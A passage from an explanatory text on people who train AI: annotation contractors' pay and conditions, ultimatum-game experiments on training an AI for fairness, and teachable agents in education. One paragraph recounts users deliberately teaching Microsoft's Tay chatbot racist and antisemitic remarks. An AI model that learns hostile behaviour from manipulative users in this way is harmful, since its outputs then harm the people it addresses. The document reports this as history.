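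The average also combines very different jobs, from lawyers paid several hundred dollars an hour to video taggers paid $16. It doesn't show how many contractors earn a living. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and other contractors who had been waiting weeks for a task. Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid", but $4 million a day split among all of them would be 80 cents each, so most can't be working at any one time.

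### The Oxford Economics survey

*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025) reports the largest survey of these workers' motives. In October 2025, Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of Outlier's US annotators and analysed 914 responses. About 84% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. More than half spent under 20 hours a week on annotation, and 23% also had a full-time job.

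Respondents said how far they agreed with six statements about what had drawn them to the work:

| Drawn by | Agree or strongly agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Additional income | 94% | 75% |
| Setting their own hours | 93% | 69% |
| Flexibility to fit work around other commitments | 91% | 74% |
| Interest in the AI industry | 69% | 35% |
| Money for hobbies and personal interests | 61% | 32% |
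| Professional development | 58% | 26% |

Income and flexible hours are by far the most common reasons, especially among people who agreed strongly. Two-thirds also agreed that interest in AI was a reason, but this doesn't show that it was their main one, because they could agree with every statement and weren't asked to choose the most important. Galaxy Zoo's survey included that question, and the answers gave a considerably different view of people's motives.

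Two of the six statements, on hours and flexibility, are nearly the same. None of the six mentions the reason many annotators gave Dzieza, that they couldn't find other work. Other answers suggest that this reason was fairly common. About 16% of respondents did only freelance work and were looking for a job, and 87% used their earnings to cover living costs. If annotation work were no longer available, 39% said they would cut their spending and 13% said they would go into debt.

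Half of the respondents saw themselves working in AI or a related field in five to ten years. Three-quarters wanted to use their new skills in future AI or technology jobs, but fewer (57%) believed the work would help them get another AI job. Getting one may be difficult because the companies' contracts typically forbid annotators to name the client or describe the project in detail. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down because workers can't ask for what they are worth without proof of their experience.

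Scale AI paid for the study and helped prepare the questions. Oxford Economics also needed the company's written permission to publish, so Scale AI could have withheld an embarrassing result. This doesn't make the percentages false, but it does mean the company influenced what was asked and controlled whether the answers came out. The published report doesn't give a response rate, so we can't tell how many people ignored the email.

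The choice of respondents matters more, because the list probably left out people whom Outlier had dismissed or who had left over low pay. The arrangement has worked out best for current workers, so the survey is better evidence of why people stay than of why they leave. Respondents also did a wide range of work. The largest groups did language tasks and creative writing, and only 3% had worked mostly on rubrics.

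Futurism reports on much bleaker research by a union, the Communications Workers of America, which found in 2025 that 22% of the AI training workers it asked had experienced homelessness. The union wants to organise these workers, so it has an interest in the result, and it probably reached different people.

### What workers told reporters

Many of the people Dzieza interviewed had lost work to the kind of system they were now training. Katya, who like most interviewees used a pseudonym, had moved from journalism to content marketing before AI took over much of that work. Chris drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the producers began using ChatGPT to do it. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, had lost 85% of her work in a year, and the only job listings that matched her skills were for training AI.

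Several of them liked the work at first. Katya had fun with the models and thought the pay was very good. "It was like having a real job," she said. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. A later project was almost identical, but it paid $8 an hour less and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to had seen demands rise and pay fall as a project went on.

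Lindsay was one of about 5,000 people who tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour on a Mercor project for Meta. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early, then invited the workers to do the same job for $16 an hour, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states at that rate, but that people already on the project could continue if they wanted to. Many did because they needed the money.

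Mercor also has workers install a program called Insightful, which tracks what they do on their computers. Mercor can deduct pay for time that the program counts as unproductive. Chris was so worried about missing his targets that he turned the program off and read the instructions without pay. A retail expert's target for each stumper dropped from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched Insightful off and asked chatbots to help her write requests that they couldn't answer.

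All the companies forbid this, since their clients are paying for human expertise. Mechanical Turk workers took similar shortcuts when they earned a few cents a task. The retail expert was on an hourly contract in her own field, but like them she had a reason to hurry.

Tasks often arrived without notice and ran out quickly. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, waited five weeks for a project that managers kept promising would start soon. When tasks appeared at seven one evening, just as her child came home, she did as many as she could and ended up screaming at the child over something lost for school.

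The screenwriter Ruth Fowler had a similar experience. In an extract published by Longreads (2026), she writes that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. In *I Work in Hollywood*, she recounts that a team leader messaged her at midnight to say that these were "tasks", not jobs, and that she should think of them as a bonus.

The four freelance journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* had more varied experiences. Khaleda Khan spent six months correcting xAI's chatbot, Grok, on languages, accents and invented facts. She was surprised by how many of her reporting skills she could use, and earned more than she had in journalism. Darius Osborne didn't use his reporting skills at Meta, but the steady income let him keep freelancing. Bisma Farooq, who earned commission for each task,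 found the competition for assignments exhausting and stopped. Bettina Blass spent a year and a half teaching a German start-up's tool to write news articles, for less than she usually earned by writing articles herself.

Khan's job and Katya's first project resembled the work that OpenAI's raters enjoyed, which was varied and let them use what they knew. Farooq's job was closer to ordinary piecework. Being a professional does not by itself make AI training interesting, and much of the work that companies offer graduates, such as tagging videos, hardly uses their education.

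### The companies' replies

Heidi Hagberg, a Mercor spokesperson, told Dzieza that the company's contracts are for projects, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. In response to Fowler, Mercor said it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. It also says contractors choose when and how much to work. The companies say they need monitoring to count hours accurately and catch people who use AI.

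The point about clients is largely true. A developer might find that its model is weak at chemistry, order a batch of chemistry problems, and then halt the project while it tests whether they helped. It may then ask for only organic chemistry problems, or for no more work. If the new tasks take longer than the middleman estimated, the middleman cuts pay or tells people to work faster. A senior employee at one of these companies told Dzieza that developers withhold information from the middlemen as well.

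This explains the sudden stops, but the companies decide who loses money because of them. They could pay people a small sum for staying available, or recruit fewer of them. Because the companies treat workers as independent contractors, they owe no overtime or sick pay and can keep thousands of people waiting without paying them. In the six months before Dzieza's article, plaintiffs filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor, arguing that it controls workers too closely to call them contractors. Scale AI was settling a similar case.

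These accounts seem to contradict the survey, in which 93% of people said they were drawn to the work by the chance to set their own hours. This is partly because most of Dzieza's examples come from Mercor, while the survey covered Outlier. The survey question was also about what had attracted people, not whether they got it. Someone can join for the flexible hours, then get a message at dinner time about tasks that are gone within an hour. Unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a reporter, but workers who fear losing their next project may keep quiet.

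### Helping to automate one's own profession

A documentary-maker told Mimi that he was "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Futurism reports that Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, joked about training AI to take her job someday. People who see this danger still take the work, usually because they think refusing would achieve nothing. Thousands of others have applied, they reason, so someone else would teach the model the same things and they would be unable to pay their rent.

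Suppose 1,000 screenwriters can each earn $10,000 by training a model, and each one who does so lowers every screenwriter's future income by $30. A screenwriter who takes part gains $10,000 and loses $30 through her own work, so she is better off taking part than refusing, whatever the other 999 decide. But if all of them take part, each gains $10,000 and loses $30,000, which leaves them all $20,000 worse off than if none had. If somebody else would replace anyone who refused, refusing wouldn't even save the $30.

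This argument depends on how easily the company can replace someone. It can clearly replace people who tag videos, but it has much more trouble replacing an expert in a rare field, which is one likely reason some lawyers can get $400 an hour. If such an expert refuses, the developer may have to wait, pay more or accept worse data. The people whose refusal would matter most are therefore often those who can best afford to refuse. Lindsay, who hates generative AI but needed money for rent, could have changed very little by refusing.

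Many of these workers also have less to lose than the argument assumes. Chris had already lost his old job when he started writing for Mercor. The harm from his work falls mainly on other writers who still have jobs, or on students who hope to get one. That makes it easier to understand why he accepted the work, but it weakens the excuse that he is only hurting himself.

The argument is also no answer to someone who objects to taking part at all. Katie, the Mechanical Turk worker who stopped tagging photographs of border crossings, presumably knew that another worker would tag them. She gave up the income anyway because she didn't want to do the tagging herself.

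The argument also applies only to people who decide alone. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who studies automation, told Dzieza that entire professions could end up in a race to the bottom if companies get each worker to sell her data before somebody else undercuts her. He suggests organisations similar to unions that would own the data collectively and bargain over its price. In the example above, the screenwriters could refuse together or demand more than $30,000 each.

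Such an organisation would be hard to build. Secrecy rules prevent workers on different projects from discussing their work with each other. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, points out that Uber drivers have to be in the city where they work, whereas a data company can recruit elsewhere if its workers organise. And if AI systems can write rubrics from existing reference answers, as they did in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, even a successful boycott might only slow the developers down.

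Some of the journalists didn't think they were putting themselves out of work. Osborne often feels that he is training his replacement, but seeing how much human labour the systems need has convinced him that they are still far from matching journalists. Khan and Blass hope that AI will take over routine sports scores and press releases and leave reporters the better stories. They may be right, and they have worked with these systems more closely than most people. But if self-perception theory is right, someone who has spent months training a chatbot may come to think it is fairly harmless because she trained it.

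### Prizes and authorship: Humanity's Last Exam

Experts have also written questions to stump AI models for very different rewards. In late 2024 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked researchers for questions at the limits of their fields, to build a test called Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) describes the process. A contributor first tried her question on several leading models and could submit it only if they failed. Other experts then reviewed it.

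The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them researchers, professors or holders of graduate degrees. The final test has 2,500 questions, so even if all 550 prizes went to questions in the test, about 1,950 questions earned no money.

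Authorship of a widely read paper may be worth more than $500 to an academic, because she can show it to a future employer. Mercor's experts can't earn this kind of reward, because their contracts forbid them to name the client. The exam's contributors could write one question and go back to their usual jobs, so their participation is weak evidence of whether people like Katya would work for credit instead of wages. Some contributors probably also enjoyed finding a question that the best models couldn't answer, though the organisers didn't survey them about their motives.

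## Giving up money to teach a machine fairness: the ultimatum game experiments

Mercor's lawyers and bankers earn money by improving a chatbot, but some people give up money to change how a machine behaves. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, studied this behavior with a bargaining game. They told some players that their choices would train an AI and compared them with players who heard nothing about training. Several motives could explain why people make such a sacrifice.

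Treiman got the idea from her own social media feed. In Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, she explains that she deliberately swipes past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. This takes her almost no effort. The experiments tested whether people would also train an AI when it meant giving up money for somebody else's benefit.

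### How refusing an offer can teach

The ultimatum game has two players and one sum of money, say $10. The proposer decides how to split it, and the responder accepts or refuses. If she accepts, each player gets the proposed share. If she refuses, both get nothing.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and that about half of responders refuse offers below 20%. Responders who refuse give up money themselves. If the proposer offers $2 and keeps $8, refusing costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept, and a proposer who expects everyone to reason this way should offer as little as possible.

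When the two players never meet again, a refusal can only punish the proposer. If the proposer is a program that learns, refusals can also raise its later offers. Suppose an AI splitting $10 tries to earn as much as it can and is choosing between offering $5, which everybody accepts, and offering $2. If people accept 70% of the $2 offers, the low offer earns the AI 0.7 × $8 = $5.60 on average, so it will keep offering $2. If they accept fewer than 62.5%, the AI earns more by offering $5. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) used a similar arrangement to teach learning agents about fairness, with a simulated responder in place of people.

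What an AI learns from a refused offer depends on its goal. For a program built to keep the responder's earnings low, a refusal would count as a success, and the program would keep making bad offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool did not tell people how the AI would learn, so anyone who refused an offer to teach it fairness was guessing that the refusal would have that effect.

### The first two experiments

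For *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each played 24 rounds as the responder, half with a partner described as an AI and half with one described as another participant. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair.

Participants were randomly assigned to be trainers or to join a control group. The 110 trainers read that their responses would train an AI, which they would play against in a later session. During the game, a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this. The 103 people in the control group saw neither.

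The real sums were much smaller than those on the screen. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it, so accepting a $2 offer was worth ten cents if that round was picked. If each amount appeared equally often, someone who refused every unfair offer would lose five cents on average. Participants' basic pay for the six minutes was about 85 cents.

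Trainers refused more unfair offers than the control group did. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the instructions had no effect. The two groups treated fair offers alike, so the difference was limited to unfair ones.

Trainers could have been acting out of self-interest, because they expected to meet the AI later, when the bonus would rise to 15%. In the second experiment, with 339 people, Treiman and colleagues therefore added a group who read that *other* participants would face the AI and that they themselves would not. These people also refused more unfair offers than the control group. The published test results can be converted into standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another:

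| Trainers | Number | Gap from control group on unfair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, would meet the AI | 110 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, would meet the AI | 127 | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, others would meet it | 107 | 0.69 |

An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two groups of trainers in the second experiment did not differ significantly. With groups of this size, the experiment rules out a big difference between them but could easily have missed one of 0.2. Both groups also refused slightly more fair offers than the control group, probably because they were stricter about offers of $4.

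It made little difference in either experiment whether the offer supposedly came from an AI or a person. Most earlier studies had found that people accept unfair offers more often from machines than from other people. Treiman and colleagues suggest that the plain outline of a head, which stood for the human partner, provoked less emotion than a real person sitting across the table.

### A habit that outlasted the training

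*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who believed they were training an AI again played in a way that would teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit.

The new result came from a second session two or three days later. The researchers told the returning participants that their choices would no longer train an AI, but the former trainers still played as they had before. The difference between the groups in the second session must therefore have come from the first.

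Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, though the first session took only about five minutes, which seems short for forming one. People may instead have remembered how they played and seen no reason to change, or come away from the first session with a firmer idea of which offers were insulting. Whatever the explanation, a few minutes of teaching a machine can change what people do afterwards, even when they are no longer asked to teach.

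### Teaching an AI to answer offers

In the earlier experiments, a trainer who refused a bad offer could hope for better ones later. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, reversed the AI's role so that it would learn to respond to offers. In a later session, either the trainer or other participants would make proposals to it.

A self-interested trainer would now teach the AI to accept small offers. Suppose she receives an offer of $2. If she accepts, she earns $2 and helps teach the AI to do the same. In the next session she can offer it $2 and keep $8, for a total of $10. If she refuses, she earns nothing and helps teach the AI to refuse small offers. She then has to offer it perhaps $5 in the next session, which leaves her with a total of $5.

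Across three experiments, people refused unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that trainers relied more on intuition than on working out what would pay. But a person can also refuse after careful thought, if she has decided that it is worth giving up five dollars to avoid teaching a machine to accept unfair offers. Without knowing how long people took or what they were thinking, it is hard to tell a quick reaction from a firm principle.

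### Who reads the notice

Privacy laws increasingly require companies to tell people when their data will train AI and to ask for consent. Participants in the earlier experiments had no such choice; they read about the training in their instructions and usually saw a reminder throughout the game. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested what happens when people can agree to the training and decide whether to read about it.

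Most people agreed, and most did not read the information about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information refused more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on short explanations as on detailed ones, and both changed their behaviour about as much.

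People chose whether to read the notice about data, and part of the difference may be that those who read it were already more careful or more concerned about fairness. But in 2023 people were randomly chosen to be told about the training, and it still made a difference. This suggests that the information itself can change behaviour, though ticking a consent box apparently isn't enough to convey it.

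The result also means that one dataset can mix the choices of people who read the notice with those of people who don't. Suppose the AI chooses between offering $2 and $5, and a fifth of people read the notice and refuse half of the $2 offers, while the rest refuse 30%. Overall, people refuse 34% of the $2 offers and accept 66%. Offering $2 then earns the AI an average of 0.66 × $8 = $5.28, while offering $5 earns it at most $5, so it keeps offering $2. The people who read the notice have given up money without changing the AI's offers. Judging by the second experiment, longer notices would not help, because so few people start reading them.

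### Four explanations

Money could explain why trainers in the first experiment refused unfair offers, but not why people did the same for an AI that only others would meet. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, quotes Kool as saying that trainers in the first experiment realised it was "worth it to give up a little bit of money now" for a later benefit. The payments support this, since refusing every unfair offer cost a trainer five cents on average, while an AI that learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would raise the trainer's bonus in the next session from 30 cents to 75. Money also fails to explain the 2025 experiments, where it should have led trainers who would face the AI to accept unfair offers.

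People may have wanted to help those who would meet the AI later. The group that trained an AI for others fits this explanation well. Treiman and colleagues mention a more calculating version, in which people train a fair AI for strangers and assume that strangers are doing the same for them. TRIADS describes a further test in which the researchers told trainers that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI, and the results were "remarkably similar". These trainers could still have imagined users outside the study, but they had no particular person to help and no reason to expect a favour in return.

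The 2025 experiments are even harder to explain by concern for later users. When the AI would respond to other participants' offers, those participants would have earned more if it accepted small ones. A trainer who refused small offers was therefore giving up her own money to make bargaining harder for them, though she may have cared about fairness as a principle.

A third possibility is that people followed a social norm without thinking much about the consequences. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes refusal in this game as a costly punishment that people use to enforce fairness norms. Many people follow such norms more strictly when someone is learning from them. For example, an adult who normally crosses on red may wait for green when a child is watching, without thinking about the effect on the child's safety. Kool told WashU that participants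 may not have been thinking about the future and "could just be taking the easy way out".

This explanation fits the 2025 results best, and it can also account for the trainers who believed nobody in the study would meet the AI. It fits the 2026 results less well. If thinking about a learning machine were enough to trigger the norm, people who had agreed to the training without reading about it should have refused more offers too. Perhaps they ticked the box and forgot about it, whereas the reminders in 2023 made the training hard to forget.

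Finally, trainers may have wanted to look fair to the experimenters. Even a drawing of a webcam could make people feel watched, but Government Technology reports that trainers still gave up money in one of the 2024 experiments after the researchers removed the picture, so the webcam is an unlikely cause. Participants still knew that researchers would see their answers, though, and trainers could get a hint of the study's purpose from the instructions about training. The same researchers saw the control group's answers, but that group had no such hint.

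None of the four explanations covers every result. Expected gain is the weakest, since people kept refusing when they had nothing to gain and even when refusing would cost them later. The most likely main cause seems to be a norm of fairness that grows stronger when people remember they are teaching, and some trainers probably also cared about later players. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. They could easily have added a question at the end, although people who had acted without much thought might have made up a reason.

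### Habits or ideals

Developers often treat people's behavior as evidence of what they are like. The experiments undermine this assumption for cases where people know a machine is learning from them, because they may then behave the way they want the machine to behave. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer needs the data for.

Refusing low offers to teach a system fairness causes a problem when the system has to predict what people will do. Suppose an insurer trains a program to forecast which settlement offers customers will accept. If the customers who supply the data refuse half of all low offers because they want to teach the program fairness, and ordinary customers refuse only 30%, the program will overestimate how often low offers are refused. Collecting more data from the same customers would not correct the error.

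Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car. People who know that their driving will train the car might drive with unusual care, and it would learn to stop at every yellow light. She thinks this could be dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, and that the car might have to learn to run them too. The car certainly has to predict that the driver behind may not stop, and for this it needs data on people's real habits. But the developer may want the car itself to drive as people do when they are being careful.

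People's ideals are often a better guide than their behaviour to how an AI system should act. Few people would want a chatbot to copy how they answer email when they are tired. OpenAI's raters were already supposed to pick the answer they would want from an assistant, even if they wouldn't have written it themselves. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports DeepMind experiments that asked people for their ideals more directly. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group in a harvesting game. Some had to choose before they knew their own position in the group, so they couldn't pick the rule that favoured them. These participants more often chose to have the AI help the worst-off member.

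Ideals also pose problems, because people disagree about them. In the ultimatum game, nearly everyone regards an even split as fair. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with the allocation of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give a patient's age, time on the waiting list and urgency. A system will learn the ideals of the people who take the trouble to teach it.

Not everyone who wants to shape a machine wants to make it fair. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from its conversations with users. Some of them deliberately taught it to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Like the participants in the ultimatum game experiments, these users were training an AI to act as they wanted, but they gave up no money to do it.

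A developer can reduce the confusion by asking separate questions, such as "What would you do?" and "What should the system do?" It can also record who knew about the training, to compare informed and uninformed people later. The 2026 study recommends documenting these shifts. Doing so would prevent the developer from treating the average of the two groups as typical behaviour, though it would not show which group's answers are better.

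### Small sums and other settings

The trainers gave up real money, but very little. Refusing an unfair offer could cost them at most 15 cents, and only if that round was the one that counted. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher. Someone who gives up five cents to make an AI fairer might not give up $50. The researchers suggest raising the stakes gradually to find out when people stop making the sacrifice.

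The game is also unusually simple, with one decision, an obvious standard of fairness and a clear way to punish. Trainers never saw the AI improve, unlike the players in Sophie's Kitchen, who could watch how the agent responded to their feedback. In the first two experiments the offers followed a set schedule, so refusing one did not change the next. Watching an AI learn might lead people to give up more money, or they might stop as soon as it had learned enough. Treiman and colleagues propose testing other bargaining games and decisions about allocating kidneys or help for homeless people.

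Today's language models might not need this lesson. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, had models play the ultimatum game and found that some came close to the selfish prediction, some behaved like people, and some offered more than half of the money, which is too much by the standard the trainers were trying to teach.

Outside the laboratory, people who learn that their work trains AI do not always try to improve it. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied photographers on Unsplash, a free picture site, after it released a set of images for commercial AI use. Photographers whose pictures were included left the site more often than usual, and those who stayed uploaded new work more slowly. They had no obvious way to teach an AI anything through their choice of pictures, and no reason to think that doing so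 would make it treat anyone more fairly. Withholding work was the only response open to them that a developer might notice.

TechRadar's *Thousands of YouTubers are letting AI firms train models* reports that creators can opt in to letting around 18 AI developers train on their videos, and that many have done so without direct payment. The default is no, so they had to choose this deliberately. TechRadar suggests that they want to influence how AI presents information, which would make them rather like the trainers in the ultimatum game. That is possible, but it is the article's interpretation and isn't based on a survey of the creators. Most participants in the 2026 experiment also agreed to AI training, but didn't then read what it was for.

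## Students who teach an agent in order to learn: Betty's Brain and its successors

Players of the ultimatum game changed their behaviour when they believed an AI was learning from them. Schoolchildren can also study harder because they believe they are teaching a software character, called a *teachable agent*. Like DiagnosUs users, these students learn by helping, but nobody needs the information they give the agent.

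Teachers have long asked pupils to tutor one another. A classmate might learn little from a confused explanation, but a software pupil is not harmed by one and is always available.

### A map of causes and effects

Betty's Brain, developed by researchers at Stanford and Vanderbilt, covers subjects with long chains of cause and effect, such as food webs and global warming. *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect* (Chase, Chin and colleagues, 2009) describes how a pupil names her agent and chooses its appearance, then draws it a map with boxes for the things she has read about and arrows that show how each affects the next.

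Suppose she is teaching the agent about fever and draws four arrows:

| Cause | Effect of an increase |
|---|---|
| Germs | Raise the brain's set point (the temperature it aims for) |
| Set point | Lowers blood flow to the skin |
| Blood flow to the skin | Raises heat release |
| Heat release | Lowers body temperature |

She asks what happens to body temperature if germs increase. The agent follows the arrows: the set point goes up, so blood flow goes down, so heat release goes down, so body temperature goes up. Each "lowers" arrow reverses the direction of change, and the two in this chain cancel out, so the agent correctly answers that the temperature rises.

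If she had marked the last arrow "raises", the chain would have only one reversal, and the agent would answer that germs cool the body. The screen highlights each arrow in turn, so she can trace the wrong answer to that arrow. To correct the agent, she has to work out what she herself misunderstood.

Two mistakes can cancel out. If she also marked the second arrow "raises", the chain would have no reversals and the agent would give the right answer for the wrong reasons. The software can therefore test a map on every possible question and compare it with an expert's hidden map. It marks correct answers green, wrong answers red, and correct answers reached by a wrong route yellow.

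### Working harder for an agent than for oneself

Chase and colleagues tested whether students try harder when they think they are teaching. In the first study, 62 eighth-graders in California used Betty's Brain for two 50-minute lessons on fever. The researchers told half of them that the character on the screen was their pupil and that the map would teach it. They told the others that the character represented them and that the map would help them learn. Both groups had the same text and software, which could use the map to answer questions.

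Pupils could also chat online or play a quiz game, so they had attractive alternatives to studying. Those who were teaching an agent nevertheless spent nearly twice as long reading the text. They also worked more on their maps:

| Measure | Teaching an agent | Learning for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the map per day | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| Times per day they tested the map with a quiz | 3.8 | 1.7 |
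| Accuracy of lower achievers' maps, first day | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy of lower achievers' maps, second day | 28.5% | 9.9% |

On the second day, the agents played the quiz game using their maps, while the other pupils answered for themselves, so the pupils who taught agents had an extra reason to improve their maps. The first day is better evidence because these pupils did not yet know that their agents would compete. The gap in reading time was also widest that day.

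A written test on the third day had easy questions about facts in the text and harder ones, such as why a dry nose might mean that a dog has a fever. The pupils who had taught an agent did better than those who had studied for themselves, mainly on the harder questions. On the hardest ones, the lower achievers who had taught an agent scored as well as the higher achievers who had studied for themselves.

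Two classes took each version of the lesson, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the classes rather than the lesson. But the same science teacher taught all four classes, and the two groups' earlier marks were almost identical.

### What pupils said when the agent failed

In the second study, 24 fifth-graders from a high-achieving private school spent an hour each with the software and said what they were thinking during the quiz game. Afterwards, they could prepare for a harder round. Every pupil with an agent chose to do so, compared with 64% of the others. Among those who prepared, pupils with an agent spent an average of 8.6 minutes on it, while the others spent 2.5.

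This comparison is less well controlled than the first because only the agents could answer questions from the map, so pupils with an agent also had more to do. They did not learn measurably more, averaging 0.85 out of 2 per test question against 0.95 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The text was written for pupils three years older.

The recordings are more informative about motives. Pupils spoke as if their agents had thoughts ("He totally knows this one") and shared the credit and blame with them. When an agent got an answer wrong, one child said, "Poor Diokiki… I'm sorry, Diokiki." Another said, "Whoa, I really need to teach him more." Daniel Schwartz, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that children know the characters aren't alive but get involved in the story.

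Chase and colleagues suggest three reasons for the protégé effect. The first is that pupils feel responsible for teaching the agent properly. The second is that the agent protects their pride, because a wrong answer is partly the agent's failure, or a failure of teaching, and reflects less on their own intelligence. The third is that pupils can easily see how to improve the agent. A child who thinks she is bad at science may see no point in trying, but she can see that the agent's faulty arrow needs replacing.

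The recordings support the first reason best. The evidence on pride is mixed. Pupils with an agent talked much more about who was to blame for a wrong answer, but they blamed themselves alone about as often as the others did (0.54 times per wrong answer, against 0.65), and otherwise blamed the agent or both. After a wrong answer, 60% of the pupils with an agent expressed some unhappiness, compared with 7% of the others. The agent may have made it easier to admit failure, as Chase and colleagues think, but the children may also have felt sorry for it.

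### SimStudent: learning rules from examples

The agent in Betty's Brain takes its answers from the pupil's map, while SimStudent, an agent that pupils teach algebra, works out rules from examples. If a pupil shows it that the first step in solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 is to subtract 5 from both sides, SimStudent might conclude that it should always subtract the last number on the left. That works for 2*x* + 7 = 15, but for 3*x* − 5 = 10 it would subtract 5 when it should add 5. The pupil has to notice the mistake and show it the right step, and SimStudent then revises its rule.

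SimStudent also prompts pupils to justify their corrections. In two school studies, pupils who gave deeper explanations learned more. Explaining may have helped them learn, or they may have explained well because they already understood more.

According to The Hechinger Report, pilot studies found that pupils who cared about their SimStudent's success learned more, but only up to a point. Noboru Matsuda, one of SimStudent's creators, tried to increase pupils' interest with game shows in which their agents competed for ranking, but pupils challenged weak opponents to collect points instead of teaching their agents better. Similarly, the Tetris trainers who saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty gave plenty of feedback without producing a better player.

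### A pupil that already knows the subject

Older agents could process only a few kinds of input, and programming SimStudent or an agent in Betty's Brain for a task could take over a thousand lines of code. A language model can discuss almost any subject in ordinary sentences, but it is usually better at the subject than the person teaching it. If a student explains a loop badly and the model writes correct code anyway, she doesn't find out that her explanation was bad.

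*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox" in which the developer asks a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows very little. *StudentSim* (2026) summarises research in which teachers found the resulting simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to play ignorant. Chrysalis, a system from the University of Waterloo, tells GPT-4o that it knows nothing about the topic, must learn exactly what the student teaches it, and must never teach the student. This usually works for a while, but a model may drop the role when a student asks certain questions.

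In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied such lapses in simulated children that teachers use for practice. One simulated child was supposed to have a fixed misunderstanding of subtraction. The researchers collected cases in which it had shown too much knowledge and put the same questions to several models. GPT-5.3 also showed too much knowledge in 62% of the subtraction cases when it got only the question that had caused the lapse, and in 70% to 90% when the earlier conversation was included. Testing a model on single questions will therefore make it look like a more convincing beginner than it is in a real lesson.

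More capable models generally kept to the role better, but giving a model more time to reason didn't help, and made lapses slightly more common in conversations. A model had already failed in every one of these cases, so the percentages don't show how often lapses happen in ordinary use.

A second remedy is to limit what the model can use. TeachYou, a 2024 system for programming students, keeps a record of what the student has taught the agent and has the model answer from that record. In *LLMs Protégés*, Kucharavy, Vallez and Percia David (2025) used a simpler method and had the model make one false claim, that the running time of every program grows in proportion to the amount of data. This is true of a program that reads each name on a list once, but a program that compares every name with every other takes about four times as long when the list doubles. Students had to find the error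 by questioning the model.

The most drastic remedy is to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model no longer has the answer to give away. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained a small model towards wrong answers to questions about the programming language Python, while trying to preserve its other knowledge. The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Training it this way on 10% of the questions on the chosen topics lowered its score to about 75%, and training it on 40% lowered its score to below half. But human beginners tend to make particular mistakes for particular reasons, and a model with a lower score does not necessarily make the same ones.

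### Teaching ChatGPT to place eight queens

In *Learning by teaching with ChatGPT*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching a language model helps people learn to program. According to the preprint, *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT* (2024), 41 university students watched three videos about the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Twenty then had up to an hour to guide ChatGPT, which played a student seeking help, to a program that solved the puzzle. The other 21 wrote the program themselves.

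Afterwards, everyone took a knowledge test and wrote an outline of the solution in pseudocode, a mixture of code and ordinary language. These are the average scores, adjusted for what the students knew beforehand:

| Test | Taught ChatGPT | Wrote the program themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 15) | 11.86 | 10.53 |
| Clear structure (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.17 |
| Readability (out of 5) | 2.95 | 2.83 |
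| Correctness (out of 5) | 3.79 | 3.82 |

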